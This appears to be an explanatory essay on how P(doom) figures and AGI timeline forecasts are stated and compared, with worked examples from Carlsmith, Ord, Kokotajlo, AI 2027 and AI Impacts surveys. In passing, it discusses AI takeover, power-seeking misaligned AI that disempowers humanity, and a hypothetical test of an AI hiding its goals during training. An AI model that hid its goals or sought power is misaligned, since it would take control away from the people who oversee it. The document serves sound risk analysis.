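| No transformative AI | Small to moderate gains | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative AI, people stay in charge | Faster, but no explosion | 25% | 70% | 20% |
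| AI takes over and people flourish | Perhaps 20–30% a year | 6.25% | 10.5% | 64.8% |
| Doom, misaligned from the start | | 12.5% | 9% | 8% |
| Doom, aligned at first | | 6.25% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| **P(doom)** | | **18.75%** | **19.5%** | **15.2%** |

A law that halved the chance of a takeover would halve P(doom) in every column, because both routes to doom begin with a takeover. It would also lower the chance of enormous wealth under a friendly AI, by about 5 points in "Machines of Loving Grace" and by 32 points in "Grok Will Know Better". Someone who believed the last column might therefore oppose the law, while someone who believed the middle one might think it obviously worth passing, although it would improve safety about as much in both.

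They might even agree on every probability and still differ about whether to build the AI. Growiec and Prettner ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for 30% growth instead of 1.75%, if the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. If the benefit of extra consumption fades somewhat faster, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of growth can raise, and the planner accepts at most 0.28%. (The text of the paper has 0.0028%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the probability 0.0028.)

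### Horizon and yearly risk

One person says 10% by the end of 2035 and another says 10% by the end of 2100. To compare them, assume that the risk is the same every year from the end of 2026. If r is the yearly risk, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 90% gives

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/n)

Suppose two people both estimate a 10% chance of doom, one by 2035 and the other by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the first estimate implies an annual risk of about 1.2% over 9 years, and the second implies about 0.14% over 74 years. The person with the shorter horizon therefore thinks each year is about eight times as dangerous. If these annual risks stayed constant, that person would have to estimate a 58% chance by 2100, and the other would have to estimate 1.3% by 2035.

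The risk need not be constant over time. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, and thinks the danger will be over within a few years of its arrival, could give 10% for both 2035 and 2100 without contradiction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel falls between constant risk and risk that ends early. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert said 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. Harford cites AI-generated forecasts that are also much lower for the near term, with less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050 for AI killing around a billion people.

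Some people give a figure for doom *ever*. Even a small yearly risk, if it stays constant, adds up to near certainty over enough time. At 1.2% a year humanity would last about 85 years on average, and at 0.14% about 700. So a person who says "10% ever" must expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero, perhaps because they think people who survive the arrival of superintelligence will be safe from it for good.

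Others count from the arrival of AGI, as Paul Christiano does when he forecasts what will happen within ten years of powerful AI. This separates the danger of the technology from its date. But two people who both put doom at 20% within ten years of AGI can still disagree about the chance of doom by a given year. If one is sure AGI will come in 2030 and the other is sure it will come in 2060, the first thinks doom by 2040 is 20% likely and the second thinks it is practically impossible.

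Time horizons can also change when people repeat a figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later describes it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". This shortens the period from ten years to a little over four, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. The mistake may come from another post that week, in which Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from Anthropic, wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone before the decade is out. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon.

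According to the same report, Hinton told the BBC that he used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. His percentage has hardly changed. He said about 10% in 2023 and has mostly said 10–20% since 2024. If 10% covered forty years then and covers ten years now, the yearly risk has quadrupled. But the percentage may not apply to the shorter period. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, he gave 10–20% for "the coming decades".

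### If AGI is built

Chloe thinks there is a 90% chance of AGI this century and an 11% chance of doom if it comes. Omar puts AGI at 20% and doom given AGI at 50%. Multiplying each person's two figures gives both of them a P(doom) of about 10%.

If AGI arrives, Chloe's P(doom) rises to 11% and Omar's to 50%. Omar may have sounded relaxed about AI for years because he thought AGI was unlikely, but he would now be much more worried than Chloe. If new results persuade him before then that AGI is 90% likely, his P(doom) rises to 45%, even though he has learned nothing about how dangerous AGI is.

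This kind of difference is harder to spot when an estimate depends on a longer chain of conditions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives probabilities for six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of Nadia, an invented forecaster.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith | Nadia |
| --- | --- | --- |
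| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 20% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 70% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% |
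| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **5.3%** |
| All six, once the first is true | 7.9% | 26% |
| All six, once the first four are true | 38% | 52% |

Nadia and Carlsmith give almost the same overall probability of doom. If we assume that somebody can build such systems, her probability is more than three times his. If we also assume that AI has done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, their probabilities are fairly close again, because most of their disagreement was about whether AI would do that much damage.

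Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also exaggerate disagreement. Someone who put each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities ten points higher would have a P(doom) of 12%, more than twice his 5%. In May 2022, about a year after making his report public, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

His figure covers only existential catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power because of problems with its goals. He says there are many other ways to worry about AI, so his total P(doom) would have to include risks such as misuse and war. The total would also be higher if the cutoff were later than 2070.

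The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave estimates that varied widely with the pace of AI progress and the time horizon. If AI in 2030 were still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress were rapid, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest of these six estimates is 125 times the lowest, even though they come from the same panel and describe the same outcome.

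### Eight public figures

The table lists what eight people specified when they gave their figures.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Cause | Horizon | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | All humans die | AI, but not how | Next decade | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | AI, with several routes in other interviews | Coming decades | Not stated |
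| Elon Musk, 2024 | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | AI, or people using it, turned against humanity | Not stated | None; he allowed for a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe | Unaligned AI | Next hundred years | None; he allowed for efforts to reduce the risk |
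| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe | AI that seeks power | By 2070 | None |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Takeover, war and others | Within ten years of powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |

Six of the eight figures are around 10–20%, but they agree less than that suggests. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and Ord's covers a hundred, so if the risk is constant from year to year, Hubinger's figure implies ten times Ord's yearly risk. The gap is wider than that, because only Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

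Ord and Carlsmith explained their estimates at length and specified all four things. Musk and Amodei gave theirs to audiences, and people rarely have time to list conditions in an interview. They may well have had a time horizon in mind, but nobody can work it out from the number. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, recently gave a comparison instead of a number. Scribner quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", so anyone who wanted a percentage would first need his estimate for nuclear war.

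Musk and Amodei also run companies that build AI, and the risk they are estimating depends partly on what they decide to do.

### Slowdowns and fatalism

Hannah and Luis both say 5%. Hannah thinks that governments are 90% likely to slow AI development down. She puts doom at 1% if they do and 41% if they don't:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

Luis and Hannah both put the risk at 5%. Luis would give the same figure with or without a slowdown, but Hannah would raise hers to 41% if treaty talks collapsed and a slowdown became impossible. She therefore believes that nearly everything depends on the talks, while he sees no point in them.

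Some people factor humanity's expected response to the risk into their figures. In September 2026, the developer known as 15, who founded the voice-generation site 15.ai, put human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% "because I expect humanity will always find ways to intervene". Ord explained in *The Precipice* that his estimates allowed for people making substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

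When a low figure depends on people acting cautiously, listeners may still take it as a reason not to act. If politicians hear Hannah's 5%, relax, and become only 50% likely to slow AI down, the risk on her own assumptions rises to 21%.

Some critics go further and argue that any unconditional P(doom) is fatalistic, because it treats humanity's choices as something to predict, like the weather, when people are in a position to make them. If the head of an AI company says there is a 30% chance that the company will release a dangerous model, we want him to hold the model back rather than refine his estimate. Predictions can also affect what others do. An executive who announces that no rival will ever slow down signals to those rivals that his own company won't either.

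The usual reply is that hardly anyone is in that position. One participant in an online debate about P(doom) guessed that the risk would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best and worst future choices. For such a person, P(doom) is practically the same whether they try their hardest or do nothing, so they can estimate it much as they would forecast the weather. A forecast can also include the forecaster's own plans. You can be almost certain that you won't shout in the library this afternoon, even though it is entirely up to you.

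I don't think this reply defeats the argument for acting, because a tiny change in a risk to everyone can still matter a great deal.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) makes the calculation for mathematicians as a group. Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the five-way taxonomy, gave up mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, and Gowers agreed to advise his new institute. If mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. By the same arithmetic, even 0.01 points would save more than 800,000 lives in expectation. Most people surely have far less influence than that, but it can be worth using even if it is too small to change a rounded P(doom).

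People also have influence collectively, as voters do in elections that a single vote almost never decides. A public that expects a slowdown to fail will put less pressure on politicians to attempt one. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty to do far more for safety than mathematics can, especially in the short term.

The reply is weakest for governments and the heads of leading AI companies, whose decisions could move the risk by whole percentage points. They need at least two figures, one for each course they might take. A slowdown would cut the risk by 40 percentage points on Hannah's figures (1% and 41%) and not at all on Luis's (5% and 5%). The 5% that Hannah and Luis both quote doesn't show whether a slowdown would help.

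## What does a single number leave out about the belief behind it?

Someone who says "I have a two-year AGI timeline" usually has many possible dates in mind and has picked one to summarize them. It may be the mode (the most likely year), the median (the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived), or the mean (the average of all the dates, weighted by their probabilities).

Anyone who thinks AGI may never come can't give a plain mean date for it. "Never" isn't a date, so it can't be averaged, and if we count it as infinitely far away, even a 1% chance of it makes the mean infinite. They can only give a conditional mean, the average date in the futures where AGI does arrive. Most people who give a single date are probably giving the median, since forecasting sites and surveys usually report that, but some may not have a particular statistic in mind.

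Very different forecasts can have the same median. Ruth and Felix, two invented forecasters, each divide 100 points among the possible dates, and both have a median at the end of 2032.

| AGI arrives | Ruth | Felix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–28 | 2 | 16 |
| 2029–30 | 13 | 20 |
| 2031–32 | 35 | 14 |
| 2033–35 | 40 | 10 |
| 2036–50 | 9 | 20 |
| After 2050 | 1 | 12 |
| Never | 0 | 8 |

Felix thinks AGI by the end of 2028 is eight times as likely as Ruth does. He also gives a 20% chance that there will be no AGI by the end of 2050, while she gives 1%. He has more reason than Ruth to prepare now, and more reason to worry that the preparations will be decades too early.

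Ruth's summary figures lie close together. Her most likely years are 2031 and 2032, and her mean is early 2034. Felix's most likely years are 2029 and 2030, but his conditional mean is about 2040 if the 12 percentage points he puts after 2050 centre on 2080. If they centre on 2150 instead, the mean is about 2049, even though his forecast for the next 24 years is the same. Asked for a single year, Felix could truthfully answer 2030, 2032 or 2040.

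### Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026, which Toby Ord describes in his essay for Forethought, had much the same shape as Felix's. It was for TED-AI, meaning AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The likeliest year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of TED-AI by then, because so much of the probability lay in a long tail of later dates. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

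Ord also splits the forecast by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The next term was the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

"Four years" fairly summarized Kokotajlo's median at the time. Ord thinks almost everyone would have heard it as "between 3 and 5 years", and that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If Kokotajlo explained his whole forecast to a clever policymaker, Ord expects the policymaker would say something like Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord calls that "a pretty good summary", though it understates how much the distribution rules out.

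Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape. Well-informed people disagree so much about the date that anyone with a narrow forecast would have to consider some of them very unlikely to be right. Many of them are also unsure. The 2023 forecasts for remote jobs by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil overlapped a good deal, even though their medians were far apart. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo's 80% interval in January 2026 ran from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

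### How people read *AI 2027*

Many people know Kokotajlo only for the year 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI companies fully automate coding and reach superintelligence in that year. Lifland explains on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-writers couldn't find good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. A story like that needs dates, and they used the year they thought most likely.

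When they began the first draft in January 2024, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median. By the time they published in April 2025, his median was 2028. He considered moving the whole story back a year, but that would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications, so he noted the difference in a footnote.

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo's record gave them some reason to take his dates seriously, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an earlier scenario of his as reading like a "basically reasonable history of the last four years". The new scenario also has a year in its title, and its introduction calls it "our best guess" and gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". The introduction also calls the story "one of many possible futures", but readers can more easily forget that. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had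 been their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian, the Independent and others ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several of these stories compared the old mode with a new median. Some also took dates from the project's website that were based on Lifland's settings and attributed them to Kokotajlo.

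Kokotajlo's mode had moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median by two to three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Comparing the old mode with the new median makes the delay look like three to four years. The newspapers were right about the direction, since both measures had moved later.

The AI Futures Project also lists the two men's median dates for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI. It roughly estimated the oldest figure from a probability Kokotajlo had given for 2040.

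| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Their dates then moved earlier again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Both men's medians moved about a year and a half earlier in April, and slightly earlier again in August. On 30 September, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028.

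Six weeks later he thought it would probably happen in 2027. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Provided nobody deliberately slowed progress, they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, so at the top of that range the median was back in 2027.

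The headline year moved to the end of the decade and then back. Readers who followed only that year missed that Kokotajlo's 80% interval already began in 2027 when newspapers reported the delay.

### Which disputes about timelines remain?

Ord suspects that much of the argument between "short" and "long" timelines comes from people "describing different parts of the same elephant". People who worry about AI, and people who sell it, talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, even if it isn't the most likely outcome. More cautious people say that AI will more likely take ten or twenty years than just a few. Ord believes both, since he puts about a one in five chance on transformative AI within five years and his median is more than a decade away.

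A reader can test his claim on a particular dispute by turning each side's statement into a probability that the same event happens by a given date. "We could have it by 2029" might mean at least 10% by 2029, and "it will probably take until the late 2030s" might mean less than 50% by 2035. A single probability distribution can satisfy both, so the two sides might hold the same view. They do disagree if one gives the event a 15% chance by 2029 and the other gives it 55%.

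Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree in that second way. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked them about a feedback loop in which AI keeps making better AI, using a fixed supply of chips, until many years of progress fit into months. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave this a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. He said that Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%, and that this is probably their biggest disagreement.

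A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, while 20% is 1 to 4 and 10% is 1 to 9. Moving Erdil up to 50% would therefore take evidence that is four to nine times as likely if the feedback loop is coming as if it isn't. That is strong evidence, though a few good experiments might supply it. Patel reports that both men thought the gap was not huge, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so a headline writer could easily have presented him as thinking there is plenty of time.

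Two short summaries of Kokotajlo's views in the same episode are inaccurate. The introduction says that he "expects superintelligence next year", but in the conversation he calls the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and says it may take until 2028 or 2029. When Patel suggests that he thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrects him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI *unless* the companies slow down substantially.

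By contrast, some people who seem to be on opposite sides hardly disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects the AI Futures Project's view that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. He puts the probability under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If his figure is 45% and Kokotajlo's is 55%, they disagree about whether it will probably happen, but very little evidence could make them swap places. Mowshowitz advises equally against plans that work only if the crucial events come after 2027 and plans that work only if they come in 2027.

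The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) raises a deeper objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He thinks METR's report, which covers only AI research, gives many people with long timelines no reason to change their minds about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as more AI research, so an AI that is good at such research should get there quickly. These people think the step also needs data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researcher is, and Tadepalli finds that plausible.

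Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company has probably been giving its researchers more chips for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if the true speed-up were even 7 times, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about that kind of trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster. Even if Tadepalli and Kokotajlo both published full distributions, they would still disagree about what is speeding up AI research and how far the speed-up can go.

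### Inside views and all-things-considered views

A probability may also not show how much of it is the speaker's own opinion. In *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, a forum user puts their P(doom) at 50%, even though every future they can picture in detail ends badly if AI development continues. They halve the figure because they know there must be things they haven't thought of. Someone else might say 50% because half of the futures they picture end well.

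The 100% in this example is an inside view, the probability that follows from a person's own model of how things work. The 50% is an all-things-considered view, the probability they hold after allowing for mistakes in the model and for what other people think. Someone replying to the post suggested the term "Knightian uncertainty", which refers to uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability, and the forum user agreed. But the user had expressed their uncertainty as a probability, so the distinction between inside and all-things-considered views seems to fit better.

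A simple way to get from one view to the other is a weighted average:

all-things-considered probability = w × own model + (1 − w) × everything else

where w is how far the person trusts the model. Suppose a forecaster's model puts doom at 85%, the people she respects say 10%, and she gives her model a weight of 0.4. Her P(doom) is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 10% = 40%. Another forecaster's model gives 40%, and so do the people he respects, so he says 40% whatever the weight. They might be surprised by how fiercely they argue about whether alignment will work, since her model makes failure more than twice as likely as his does.

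The AI Futures Project publishes its model's forecasts and its forecasters' own. In April 2025 two versions of the model put superhuman coding AI in 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he put some weight on the model being wrong or incomplete. In January 2026 he adjusted the model's dates in both directions. He put Automated Coder, the earlier milestone, about a year and a half later than the model did. He put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model ignored AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. In the project's August update, Brendan Halstead judged the model's forecast overconfident. He lowered the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

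Taking other people's opinions into account is sensible for one person but causes trouble when somebody averages the resulting estimates. People guessing the number of beans in a jar do well as a group if their errors are independent, because high and low guesses cancel out. But if they all write on the same sheet of paper, the first person might write 1,000. The second, an expert, would have written 5,000 but sees the 1,000 and writes 3,000. The third would have written 6,000 but sees that the first two average 2,000 and writes 4,000.

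The average on the sheet is about 2,670, but it would have been 4,000 if nobody had looked at the earlier guesses. The first guess makes up 62.5% of the final average because it was counted once directly and again as part of each later guess, while the expert's own estimate makes up about 21%. Looking may have improved the second and third people's own guesses, but it made the group's average worse if the first person knew little about beans.

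Averaging the P(doom)s on a public list counts some opinions more than once if the people on it have read one another's figures and adjusted their own. This can happen with dates too. Averaging Kokotajlo's August forecast of Automated Coder with Lifland's, for example, would count Lifland's opinion twice. Kokotajlo assumed that AI's help to programmers doubles every five months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested about three and a half, but he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it was slower. Using five months instead moves the date in the simple version of the forecast from late 2027 to May 2028.

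The "everything else" in the formula doesn't have to be other people's opinions. One participant in an online debate about P(doom) builds an outside view, meaning an estimate from comparable cases, by asking which episodes in history are most like the arrival of superhuman AI. Candidates include humans meeting Neanderthals and the first governments that tried to train a standing army that wouldn't stage a coup. Choosing and weighing these cases takes independent thought, which anyone who collected only inside views would discard. The participant admits that other people may have used some of the same cases, which would bring back a little of the double counting.

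The most useful figure to average is the one each person would give before hearing from anyone else, taking into account any historical comparisons they made themselves. For deciding whether to act on one person's advice, the useful figure is the one that person would bet on.

### How firm a probability is

Even two all-things-considered figures can differ in how easily new evidence would shift them. Suppose two people both say there is a 50% chance that a coin will land heads. One knows that the coin is fair. The other knows only that it may be biased, and treats every possible bias as equally likely. After the coin lands heads three times in a row, the first person still says 50% for the next toss, but the second says 80%.

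To see where the 80% comes from, let θ be the coin's true chance of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. Before any tosses, the second person's probability of heads is the average of θ:

P(heads) = ∫ θ dθ = 1/2

A coin with a chance θ of heads lands heads three times running with probability θ³, so after the three tosses the high values of θ count for more. The probability of a fourth head is

P(heads after three heads) = ∫ θ⁴ dθ / ∫ θ³ dθ = (1/5) / (1/4) = 4/5

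Three tails would have lowered the second person's estimate to 20%. Only the first person's 50% is firm, but asking both people for a number before the first toss would not have revealed the difference.

Nobody can toss the world three times, but a P(doom) can be firm or loose in the same way. Vera and Amir both say 20%. Vera thinks the outcome will depend mostly on luck and politics in the final months, so hardly anything she could learn before then would move her. Amir thinks it depends on whether alignment is a very hard problem. He gives that a 20% chance, with doom at 80% if it is hard and 5% if it isn't:

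0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

Next year researchers will test whether a strong AI system hides its real goals during training. Amir thinks there is an 80% chance that it will hide them if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the system does hide its goals, his odds that alignment is hard rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and his P(doom) rises to 42.5%. If it doesn't, his P(doom) falls to about 9.4%. Vera's P(doom) will be 20% whichever result the researchers get.

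Amir can't know in advance which way his estimate will move. He puts the chance of the bad result at 32%, so his average estimate after the test is 0.32 × 42.5% + 0.68 × 9.4%, or about 20%, the same as it is now. If he expected to be more worried next year on average, he ought to be more worried already. But he has a good reason to pay for the test and wait for the result before deciding what to do, while Vera has almost none.

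Some people give a range such as "10–20%" to show that their estimate isn't firm. Listeners can't tell whether the range reflects how far the estimate might move, how much the speaker's advisers disagree, or just a wish not to sound precise. Amir could be clearer by saying "20% now, and next year probably about 9% or 43%".

How firmly someone holds a belief also depends on the kind of evidence they encounter. The person who knew the coin was fair would change their mind at once on learning that somebody had swapped it. In Tadepalli's account, METR's report should change the forecasts of people who were unsure how soon AI would automate AI research, but not the forecasts of people whose doubts are about what happens after that. Both groups may have given the same date for superintelligence a month earlier.

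A person can also be more confident in a forecast than the evidence warrants. In August the AI Futures Project team had barely changed its dates but felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and according to a footnote, the forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Less than three months later, METR's figures implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

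Lifland and colleagues then did with their model roughly what the second person did with the coin. They took the futures it had already simulated and discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team didn't simply adopt the new date, because the remaining futures were very unlikely under the model, and they suspected that the model itself was wrong.

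## How much do answers change when the question is worded differently?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have worked on their figures for years, but most people who give a date or a P(doom) have thought about it for a few minutes, usually because somebody asked. Their answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Those asked about every *task* gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do them all better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave the same chance by 2116.

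These results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The response rate was about 15%, so the people who replied might have been unusually interested in AI's dangers. To reduce that risk, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment to encourage everyone to reply (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*). The team also assigned most questions at random, so the groups who saw different wordings were much alike, and any large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

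### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the two dates has appeared in every edition for which AI Impacts has published results.

| Edition | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates should nearly coincide. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and deciding when not to operate. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of those, and the same goes for every other job. So for any year t,

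P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, and it could be earlier because some tasks may belong to no occupation. Respondents instead put it about seventy years later.

Whatever holds a job together, such as setting priorities or noticing that something has gone wrong, looks like another task. Some people still reject the idea that a job is only a collection of tasks, and a co-author of a Forecasting Research Institute report, replying to a critic, calls the idea "reasonably disputed".

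Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after people had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People who read "every task" may instead think of short, tidy exercises.

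Some respondents may also have answered about what employers would do, even though the instructions for both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations date as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents hurrying through the survey could have read the question the same way.

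The researchers also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had advanced towards human level since they started working in them, and projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. Asking directly about tasks gave 24 years, and about occupations 93, so the projections support the earlier date, though each covers only one area of AI.

Between the 2016 and 2022 editions, the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. A journalist could accurately have used either "AI researchers slightly more bullish" or "AI researchers push back full automation by decades" as a headline.

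Most people hear only the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. He suggests combining the answers to both questions, which (with some other changes to the method) puts the 50% date at 2073. Few respondents may have had that year in mind. He would rather people quoted two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

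All of these dates come from before most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". The April 2026 review still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. Researchers may well have grown more worried since then. But someone can be most optimistic about the current pace and still favour a slowdown as a precaution, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much opinion has changed.

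### Asking for a year or for a probability

For every question about dates, AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take until the milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

Both formats ask about the same distribution. If you think there is a 50% chance by 2043, you would answer 2043 when asked by which year there is a 50% chance, and 50% when asked for the chance by 2043. But the group that named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task at 2040, 17 years away, and the group that gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away.

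Grace and colleagues got those two figures by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. The difference is also clear in the raw medians, which Adamczewski lists.

| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
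| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

For tasks, the median respondent who named a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median respondent who gave a probability for 20 years said 30%. The two formats conflict less for occupations. People who named years put a 10% chance 40 years away and a 50% chance 70 years away, which suggests a little over 20% at 50 years. People who gave a probability for 50 years said 10%.

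Wording also changes answers about a single, familiar job. When asked how likely machines were to be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

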